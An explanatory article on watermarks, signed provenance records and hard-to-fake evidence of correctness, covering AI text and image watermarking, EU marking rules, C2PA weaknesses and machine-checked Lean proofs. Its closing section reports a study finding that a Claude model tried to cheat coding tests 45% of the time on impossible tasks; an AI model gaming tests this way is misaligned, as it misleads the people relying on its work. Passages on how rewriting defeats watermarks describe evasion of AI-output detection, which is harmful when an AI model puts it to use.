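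The detector can still find the pattern by recalculating the scores. Words in unmarked text score 0.5 on average. In the example, the winner averages 0.5 when both draws are the same word and 0.75 when they differ, or 0.625 overall. If the model were 99% sure of one word, the two draws would differ only 2% of the time and the average would be 0.505, which is almost impossible to distinguish from chance in a short text. The full system usually ran 30 rounds per token in the published experiments, and each round added less evidence than the one before.

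This dependence on uncertainty could become a problem as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can make them more certain still. Better prose does not remove a watermark the way it removes clumsy phrases, but a more certain model may offer fewer word choices in which to embed one.

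Users do not seem to notice the watermark. In a live trial on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, ratings gave no sign that it lowered quality. Google ran that trial itself, but an outside test had largely similar results. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, applied the open-source version of SynthID-Text to two downloadable models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than rerunning the model with a different random seed. On code, it reduced correctness by up to three percentage points for one model and by too little to measure for the other.

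Images offer more places to hide a mark, because software can alter many pixels slightly without changing what the picture shows. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one neural network adds an invisible pattern to a picture and another looks for it. The pattern is added after the picture is finished, so the system works with any image generator. Google designed the mark to survive everyday changes such as compression. By October 2025 the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

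The image mark can also carry a short message, which Google can adapt to different models, users and products. This makes the mark more useful than a plain yes or no, but also more like the printer's serial number.

### What companies had deployed by December 2026

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Several competitors followed in 2026, when EU rules on marking AI content took effect.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide, and users cannot turn it off. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed many older models as marked, though less reliably in some cases.

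OpenAI announced in October that it would phase in text watermarking. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company would start with users in the EU and had no plans to make the watermark a global default at launch. OpenAI already uses Google's SynthID to watermark images.

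On 2 December, the French company Mistral published *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, which announced marking for its products. The mark is always on in Mistral's assistant, Vibe, but off by default for developers.

| Company | Text it marks | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers |
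| Google | Gemini text | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users; developers in any country can opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Mistral | Vibe text; developers can opt in | Anyone, on a public web page |

In September, Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published how it calibrated its detector. OpenAI released some figures the following month. According to Rijo, when the detector was set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, it found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It found the mark substantially less often in passages on mathematics.

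These rates correspond to sensitivities (d′) of about 3.2 and 4.0, far better than the 0.5 achieved by the university lecturers who tried to spot AI-written theses by unaided reading. But OpenAI's figures are for unedited output from its own models, whereas the lecturers had to judge whatever they were given.

A school that checked 10,000 honest essays at OpenAI's 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 100. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' stricter threshold, it would expect to flag at most one, but it would also miss more watermarked essays.

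### Checking a watermark without the key

EFF could decode the yellow dots with test pages and a magnifying glass. AI watermarks are much harder for outsiders to check, as Desyatirikov (2026) found in *Watermark Claims Under Test* when he tried to confirm that Claude's text was marked.

His test asked a model to write a sentence containing a long number and to end it with one of four fruits. A watermark based on the preceding tokens should make the choice of fruit depend on the number's last digit, and the pattern should be the same across different sentences. An earlier published version of the test found no sign of a watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1. In a redesigned version, the share of answers naming the fruit Fable chose most often varied by 57 percentage points between digits. The variation was 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that Anthropic did not then list as marked.

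Desyatirikov still had to record the result as inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand, because Fable refused to answer more often for some digits than for others. An open model with no watermark also varied by 59 points.

Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the two comparison models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as watermarked. On the same prompts, Sonnet's variation rose from 12 to 47 points and closely followed Fable's pattern. It refused none of the prompts. Haiku hardly changed, and nobody outside the company knows why. The results suggest that Fable and Sonnet are watermarked, but only Anthropic's detector can show that a given response carries a watermark.

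The privacy promises are even harder to check. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user. The published method adds no such information, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and then see which key matched a text. Tests on the text alone would not reveal this, so checking would require an independent audit of how the company assigns its keys. The yellow dots are a reason to want such an audit, because users learned what the dots recorded only after outsiders decoded them.

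### What a missing mark means

Genuine banknotes carry a watermark, so a cashier can reject a note that lacks it. An AI company instead puts its watermark on the machine's output. Finding that watermark is good evidence that the company's model was involved, but a text without one may still come from a machine. A forger has to imitate the banknote's watermark, whereas someone hiding the use of AI only has to hand in a text with no detectable mark.

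Suppose a school receives 200 essays, of which AI wrote 100. Half of the AI essays come from models whose marks the school can check, and the detector finds 80% of those marks, so it flags 40 AI essays. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags one of the 100 essays that students wrote. Of the 159 unflagged essays, 60 (38%) are AI-written. The school can take a flag seriously, but it cannot assume that students wrote the rest.

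Watermarks can fail when text is too short or too predictable. The EU's code of practice calls for marks only on text longer than 200 tokens, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, and at that length OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of the psychology passages. The gap is more serious for code, because a program often has to contain one exact term, which leaves no choice of words to carry the watermark. Anthropic says the mark can still appear in places such as comments, but Nemecek and colleagues' detector did little better than chance on code. A company that wants to know which parts of its software an AI agent wrote would do better to record this as the agent works.

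Rewriting also weakens the mark. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and Rijo's article reports that OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) explains that no watermark can withstand every determined attempt at removal. Companies reply that a completely rewritten text is arguably no longer the model's work, which is a fair answer if a person rewrote it but not if another AI model did.

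### Models and companies outside the arrangement

The printer arrangement worked because a few manufacturers made almost all the machines and acted through one association. AI companies have no such control over open-weight models once people have downloaded them. Mistral offers its marking tools to customers who run its models on their own computers, but those customers have to set up the marking and keep their own secret keys, so a user who does not want a mark can leave it out.

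Watermarks can still deter casual misuse, as the safeguards in copiers do, even if a determined person gets around them. Most people use AI through a company's website or app, and many would not bother to install a model of their own. But watermarks will do little to stop a disinformation campaign with some technical skill, which is more like a professional counterfeiter than an office worker with a copier.

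Competition used to discourage companies from marking their output. Willison (2024) cites an April 2023 OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. The only company to mark its text would lose customers, and anyone determined to cheat could use another model. Common rules reduce this problem among companies that serve the EU, much as an industry-wide arrangement let printer makers add the dots together. The rules cannot reduce it for a model that someone has already downloaded.

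Companies that mark their text each use their own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from ChatGPT. A teacher who wanted to rule out ten companies would need access to ten detectors. If each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, independently of the others, about 10% of honest essays would fail at least one check. One of the criteria in a study for the European Commission (2026) is therefore whether a single detection method could work across providers and technologies. The police had something close to this for printers, because the trade association combined the manufacturers' codes in one program.

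Access to detectors is another problem. OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because it could miss marks or give false positives. That may prevent some wrongful accusations, but it also means most teachers and editors can't check for the mark. Mistral makes its detector public and warns users about both kinds of error.

### Does a yes-or-no mark stigmatise legitimate use?

A watermark shows that a model chose many of the words, but not why somebody used the model. Masnick (2026) argues in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* that such a crude label groups people writing in a second language, and some disabled people, with those who use AI to deceive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press releases that people draft and Claude only tidies up or translates. According to The Decoder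 (2024), OpenAI had the same worry about non-native English speakers when it held back an earlier watermark.

Anthropic replies that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses. If someone asks Claude to correct grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the few corrections will often be too little text for the mark to be detectable. EU law does not require a mark for standard editing of this kind (The Next Web, 2026), but Anthropic marks everything its models write.

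This answers the objection for proofreading but not for translation. When Claude translates a letter, it chooses every word, so the letter carries the full mark even if all the ideas are the writer's. A native speaker who asks for corrections may therefore get back an unmarked letter, while an immigrant who writes the same letter in another language and has Claude translate it gets a marked one. Documents written partly by AI cause a similar problem, and Mistral warns that its detector may flag the whole document.

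The Decoder suggests that the label "AI-generated" may lose its stigma as AI writing becomes routine. That could happen, but the recruiters in the Dutch experiment still favoured strong application letters they knew were written without AI.

Much of the harm from marking depends on what people do when they find a mark. A teacher who finds one can ask the student how they wrote the essay and look at earlier drafts, but a website that automatically rejects marked text will turn away letters translated with AI along with the spam.

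## What can a signed record of origin prove?

A watermark in AI text shows, at best, that one company's model chose many of the words. A signed record can hold a fuller history, such as which country issued a passport and to whom, or which camera took a photograph and how it was edited. The record is ordinary data with a digital signature, which lets a checker detect any later change. Copying an item's appearance perfectly doesn't help a forger who cannot produce the signature, so fraudsters often try to deceive the signer instead.

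### How a digital signature works

The signer has two mathematically linked keys. The signer makes signatures with the private key, which is kept secret, and anyone may have the public key and use it to check them.

To sign a file, a computer reduces it to a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one letter of the file changes. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The checker's computer recomputes the hash from the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

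RSA, a common method, works like this with very small numbers. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the file's hash is 4, the signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is now 5, the remainder no longer matches. To sign the altered file, a forger would need the private key, which is easy to work out here because 33 is just 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, chosen to make working out the private key impractical.

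A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. It does not show who that person is, because anyone can create a pair of keys and claim to be a government. The checker therefore also needs a certificate, in which an authority the checker already trusts signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular signer. The signature also does not show that the data is true, since a passport office can sign a wrong date of birth.

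### The passport chip

Most passports now contain a chip that stores the holder's details and photograph. The issuing state hashes each group of data and signs the list of hashes. The signing key has its own certificate, which the state signs with a master key.

At the border, a reader recalculates the hashes and checks the signature on the list. It then checks the signing certificate against the state's master certificate, which the border authority should already have. If a forger replaces the photograph, the new photograph's hash does not match the list, and the forger cannot sign a new list without the state's key.

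A forger could still copy all the data, including the signature, onto another chip. Many passports guard against this with a second private key that a reader cannot extract from the chip. The reader sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip uses the key to compute a response that a copy without the key could not produce. Das and colleagues point out that even a genuine chip is vulnerable to a relay attack, in which the forger passes the reader's number to a real passport elsewhere and sends back its response.

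The reader also has to carry out every step of the check. In 2008, hackers showed a self-service machine at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport accepting a passport chip in the name of Elvis Presley. They had signed the data themselves, and the machine did not check whether the signature belonged to a real state.

When the passport reader completes the checks, the border officer knows which state issued the data and that nobody has changed it since. The officer still has to decide whether the person at the desk is the person in the photograph.

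### Genuine passports in the wrong hands

An impostor can borrow or buy the passport of someone who looks similar. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the correct ones. In further tests, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but experience did not explain why accuracy differed between officers.

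If 100 of every 100,000 travellers carried another person's passport, officers with those error rates would stop 86 of the 100 impostors and challenge about 6,000 honest travellers. With impostors this rare, real officers would probably challenge fewer people but miss more impostors.

The officers in the study decided passport applications. If they accept an impostor's photograph, the state issues a genuine passport and signs the false data, and every later check of the signature will succeed.

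In 2007 the British government estimated that about 10,000 of the roughly 6.6 million passports it had issued in a year went to fraudulent applicants. That is about 1,500 per million, roughly a hundred times the latest rate for counterfeit euro notes. Anthony Beard, whom a British court jailed in 2023, got genuine passports for criminals by finding vulnerable people who resembled them and renewing those people's passports with the criminals' photographs.

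A blended photograph lets two people share one passport. Software merges their faces into a picture that resembles both, and one of them applies for a passport with it. Either may then pass a comparison at the border. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! obtained a real passport with a photograph that merged an activist's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

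The signature was genuine, so a better one would not have stopped this. Since May 2025, Germany has required digital photographs, either taken by the passport office or sent by an approved photographer over a secure connection. This prevents the applicant from altering the picture before the state signs it. Das and colleagues call compromise at the issuing stage rare but potentially systemic, because everyone who later checks the document relies on the issuer.

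### Real notes on forged orders

The clearest example of fraud at the point of issue began in late 1924, when a Portuguese businessman, Artur Alves dos Reis, forged contracts that appeared to authorise a secret printing of banknotes for the colony of Angola. His partners took them to Waterlow & Sons in London, which already printed 500-escudo notes for the Bank of Portugal. Waterlow wanted the Bank's confirmation but let the conspirators carry the letters, and they forged the reply.

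During 1925 Waterlow delivered 580,000 notes, printed from the Bank of Portugal's own plates, with a face value of 290 million escudos. In December inspectors examined a bank that Reis had founded, and an expert from the Bank of Portugal at first found nothing wrong with its notes. The inspectors proved the fraud only when they sorted the notes and found pairs with the same serial number.

The Bank withdrew the whole design and exchanged the notes the public held, including many of Reis's. It then sued the printer, and in 1932 the House of Lords awarded the Bank £610,392.

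No security feature could have protected a shopkeeper from these notes, because the genuine printer had put every feature on them. Waterlow could have prevented the fraud by contacting the Bank directly. The serial numbers helped because they could be compared across notes, whereas any one note looked perfect. Issuers of digital signatures likewise have to control who can request a signature as well as who can copy one.

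### Signed photographs and videos

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to photographs, video, sound and documents. The group's participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support the standard. Some AI image generators also attach these records to their pictures.

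A signed record of origin is made up of manifests, which are signed lists of statements about the file. When a news photographer takes a picture, the camera can record the device and the time, calculate a hash of the image, and sign these together. If an editor later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that describes the crop and refers to the camera's manifest. The result is a history with a signature for each recorded step.

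A reader can open the file in a validator, a program that checks the signatures and hashes. The validator also checks the signers' certificates against a trust list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. If every check passes, the validator displays the file's recorded history.

The hash ties the manifest to one exact file, but files often change. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that compressing an image or changing its format breaks the match even if the picture looks the same. The standard therefore also allows a looser link, through either a watermark or a hash based on how the image looks. This link survives more changes, but an attacker may be able to make a different image that matches it and so takes on the original image's history.

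*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is genuine. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged protest, or of a screen showing an AI-generated image, because it did take the photograph.

These limits matter less for a news organisation that wants to show which footage is its own. Kodera (小寺, 2026), writing for the Japanese news site ITmedia about disinformation in Ukraine, argues that AI images now have so few visible faults that the main task is to sign genuine material, whereas people once expected signatures to help expose fakes. A signature used this way is more like a banknote's security thread than a flaw in a counterfeit. But a missing signature shows very little, unlike a missing thread, because most genuine photographs have no signed record.

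### When a camera signs a fake

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a serious fault within about a week. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack exploited it. He used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it into Nikon's own image format and loaded it into the camera. He then used the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, to produce an exact digital copy of the AI picture, which the camera signed as a photograph.

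Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate, or revoke, every certificate it had issued. Revocation is the standard response when a signer is no longer trustworthy. But validators did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced a validator to check, it rejected the pug.

The problem remained the following spring. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025. In the paper's tests, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. A newspaper and its reader, using different validators, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same picture.

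Golaszewski and colleagues carried out what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, and found several other faults:

- They replaced the trusted time stamp on a signed image without any warning from the validators, because nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp.
- The standard lets a device leave part of a file outside the signature's protection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with the location, and the researchers inserted a false one that a validator displayed.
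- Certificates expire. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.
- C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without examining the source code.

None of these attacks broke the underlying mathematics. Like the airport machine that accepted Elvis Presley, the validators skipped checks or accepted weak links between pieces of data. Developers can fix many such faults, and the researchers report that the Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard include some of the changes they suggested. The April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. Until those are addressed, the researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

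That advice seems right if the signature is the only evidence. An editor who can also phone the photographer and see the neighbouring frames loses little by looking at the signed record. The editor should treat the recorded location and time as claims to check.

### Losing the record on the way

A signed record also has to reach the person who needs it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that screenshots and most ways of uploading a file remove the record. The uploader may not be hiding anything, since platforms routinely compress images and remove data to save space.

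In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube indicated to users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would see it. In the same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported an audit in which major platforms had labelled about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

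The audit counted labels, so its failures include posts where the record survived but the platform did not act on it. Both tests also took place before the EU's marking rules applied. Several of the platforms belonged to companies that had joined C2PA, but the tests show that the companies' support for the standard had not yet given most viewers anything to check.

Kodera reports that broadcasters want an unbroken record from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen. Sony released the first camcorder that supports C2PA in 2025, and Adobe's Premiere can edit signed footage, but specialised news-editing programs cannot. A station's storage, video servers and encoders would also need to support the standard. If any of them does not, viewers receive the footage without its history, even if every journalist was careful.

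A watermark holds less information than a manifest but is harder to remove, so a validator that finds one may be able to retrieve the full record from a database. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* also suggests looking for contradictions between the watermark and the manifest. If a manifest describes a camera photograph but the image contains an AI company's watermark, a reviewer has a specific reason to investigate.

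### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as some AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, sets out one way to comply. A provider that signs the Code must normally put two marks on images, sound, video and text in files that can carry metadata (data attached to the file). One is signed metadata recording that AI generated or altered the content, and the other is a watermark that people cannot perceive. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark.

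The Code requires signed metadata but does not mention C2PA. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the requirement. IPTC promotes C2PA among publishers, but a widely used alternative is hard to name.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking by providers of new AI systems; disclosure by organisations that use AI |
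| 2 December 2026 | Marking by providers whose systems were on the EU market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Deadline for providers that signed the Code to make their watermark detectors work together |

The European Union added the four-month grace period for older systems in an amendment to the AI Act. After the February deadline, people should no longer have to try each company's detector in turn. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the permitted solutions, including a shared detector and a public signpost in the content showing which detector to use.

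By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include Adobe or Amazon, which both take part in C2PA, or the image company Midjourney.

A company can legally decline to sign the Code of Practice, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the law. Regulators may also ask it for more information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Signing does not guarantee compliance, although the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate.

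The rules are weakest where the platform tests found most of the losses. AI companies that sign the Code must try to preserve metadata on material that users give to their systems, and must forbid users from deliberately removing it. But the Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata on what people upload. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) finds it unclear whether the AI provider, the platform or both would be liable if someone stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it on social media.

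Even if every provider obeyed Article 50, an unmarked image, like an unmarked essay, could still have come from AI.

### A document made with Copilot

Microsoft's assistant Copilot is an office example of the two kinds of marking. Its documentation, updated on 1 December, describes three markers for AI-generated text in Microsoft's Office programs (Microsoft, 2026).

| Marker | What it indicates | What happens to it later |
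|---|---|---|
| Signed C2PA record | Copilot generated the file | May disappear when someone edits the file |
| Office marker | Someone created or edited the file with AI assistance | Survives editing in Microsoft's programs, but another program may drop it |
| Text watermark | An AI model generated the text | Stays with the text, but rewriting can remove it |

Suppose an employee asks Copilot for a sales report and it adds up one column wrongly. The file can have all three markers, and they will be correct because Copilot did produce it, but the total will still be wrong. If a colleague types in the right figure, the edit may remove the signed record, which would leave the accurate report with weaker evidence of its origin than the inaccurate one.

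Microsoft warns that provenance information "doesn't determine whether the content is accurate" and tells users to review AI-generated content before sharing it. It adds that the markers do not record who wrote each part or who is responsible for publishing it.

The signed record disappears because the current C2PA standard does not support Office documents that several people edit continuously. The Office marker, an identifier inside the file, takes its place but is much less specific, because it remains both in a report that a person wrote almost entirely and in one that Copilot wrote entirely. Microsoft describes only the C2PA record as digitally signed, so someone who can edit the file's underlying data could presumably add or remove the Office identifier.

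For a manager deciding whether to rely on the sales report, the markers are mainly a reason to ask who checked it. The manager would find that out more reliably from a log in which reviewers record what they examined. A reviewer could sign an entry, but the signature would show only that the reviewer claimed to have done the work.

### Who else can read the record?

The detail that makes a signed record more useful than a watermark can also expose the person who made the file. The human rights group WITNESS describes seven ways this could go wrong in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. In one, which Masnick quotes, a documentary filmmaker gives her name when she installs editing software. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and tries to send the clip anonymously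 to a press freedom group abroad, but the file still contains her name.

The filmmaker is fictional, and she could have turned the setting off if she had known about it. WITNESS also describes risks that a careful user could not avoid so easily. A government could require journalists to register their identity before publishing signed material, without any change to the standard. Someone who collected an activist's photographs could combine the times, places and device numbers into a map of the activist's movements, even if no single picture revealed much. Checking a file can also leave a record of who checked it.

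Kate Kaye, deputy director of the World Privacy Forum, told Fortune (2025) that many people think of C2PA as a simple content label and do not realise how much identifying information it may contain.

The Code of Practice addresses some of this. It encourages providers to leave private information out of the richer records and to store any personal details separately from the AI mark. It encourages them to record the AI system, the company and the time, but not the user's name. Detection services must delete submitted content immediately after checking it.

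These protections apply to AI providers that sign the Code, whereas the filmmaker's problem came from editing software that attached her name to real footage. They also would not stop a government from requiring names. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules and took part in the process that produced the Code, and it is not calling for signed records to be abandoned. It objects to systems that reveal identities by default or allow governments to demand them. A developer could meet the first objection by leaving names out unless the user chooses to add them.

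Privacy can also conflict with security. C2PA made revocation checks optional because the only method it allows is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, and the service could learn which files people are examining. This helps explain why the picture of the pug in the cockpit continued to pass. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend letting validators download a list of all revoked certificates instead. A validator could then check the list on the user's computer without revealing which picture the user had opened.

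## What evidence of correctness is hard to fake?

A sales report can carry a valid signature, a watermark and the name of the colleague who reviewed it, and still have the wrong total. Those marks mostly help show where the report came from. To judge whether it is correct, a checker needs evidence that, like a banknote's security thread, is easy to check and hard to fake, so that it would be hard to produce if the work were wrong.

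Some answers come with evidence that is hard to fake. If someone says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication shows whether they are right, although finding the two factors takes longer. A wrong pair of numbers fails this check however well someone presents it. Little everyday work is this easy to check, but in 2026 AI models made machine-checked proofs, a demanding form of such evidence, much easier to produce.

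### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs in a language like Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. The kernel rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the producer or read the proof. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. A person still has to read the claim that the proof is meant to establish.

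Writing formal proofs used to be too slow for most purposes. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran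 to more than 250,000 pages. A referee who read ten pages an hour would need over 12 years of full-time work.

Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
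- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several kernels accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

Only the first of these needed human judgement, and experts had already done most of that work. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it 20 months before the proof came out, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

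The checks show that the hypothesis is true but do not explain why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide, still assumed thirteen steps of the argument two days after the announcement. Someone can use the result without the explanation, but a mathematician needs it to apply the same ideas elsewhere.

### What if the kernel is wrong?

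On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The Lean kernel and a second proof checker, nanoda, both accepted the disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual definition. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had a different bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after another user reported the fault.

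A second proof checker can catch errors that the main kernel misses. The proof-assistant researcher Lawrence Paulson knew of no such case when he wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), and he concluded that second checkers are of little use. Within days, an AI system from OpenAI found several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and the second checker nanoda caught all of them. Even the Collatz proof needed separate bugs in the Lean kernel and nanoda, much as a forger has to imitate each security feature of a banknote by a different process.

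Lean now comes with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause errors, so the developers also made a version in another language, Rust. The Riemann proof passed both versions, so an error like the one in July is very unlikely.

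### The stated property and the wanted one

Proofs can also cover software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described proofs by Claude about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests that the libraries' developers already used. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash, so it covers only the inputs it tries. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on every input below 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). While trying to prove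 this, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, as the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports.

The guarantee covers only what somebody wrote down, which may not be all that the user wants. In the coding experiment, one program ignored refunds when it added up what club members owed. Claude could give a valid proof that this program never crashes, but members who had received refunds would still appear to owe too much. To rule out the mistake, someone would have to write down that refunds must reduce the balance and have Claude prove that the program meets this requirement too. A person who forgot about refunds when describing the task may forget them again when writing the requirement.

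Mathematicians face the same difficulty in a milder form. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, gives a plausible two-line version that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this quickly. But OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. A reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that it did, although OpenAI had not said so.

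Some statements are also too long to read casually. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions in its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

A proof about software also depends on a model of the machine. Anthropic's proofs assume that a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and of Linux matches the real ones. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of talking about "formally verified software". Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* supports this view by describing a decade of cryptographic projects in which bugs kept appearing in the code around the verified parts, while large verified parts stayed free of them.

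### Tests the producer has not seen

Most software has no proof of correctness, so its users rely on tests. A test takes little effort to run, and a failed test is convincing evidence of an error because anyone can repeat it. A pass is weaker evidence. Suppose a program gives wrong results on a fixed share of inputs and a tester picks inputs at random. The table shows how often the program would pass every test.

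| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

These figures hold only if the producer doesn't know which inputs the tester will use. A producer who can see the tests can write a program that gives the right answer for those inputs and no others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Keeping some tests secret makes this kind of cheating much harder, just as covert features make a banknote harder to forge.

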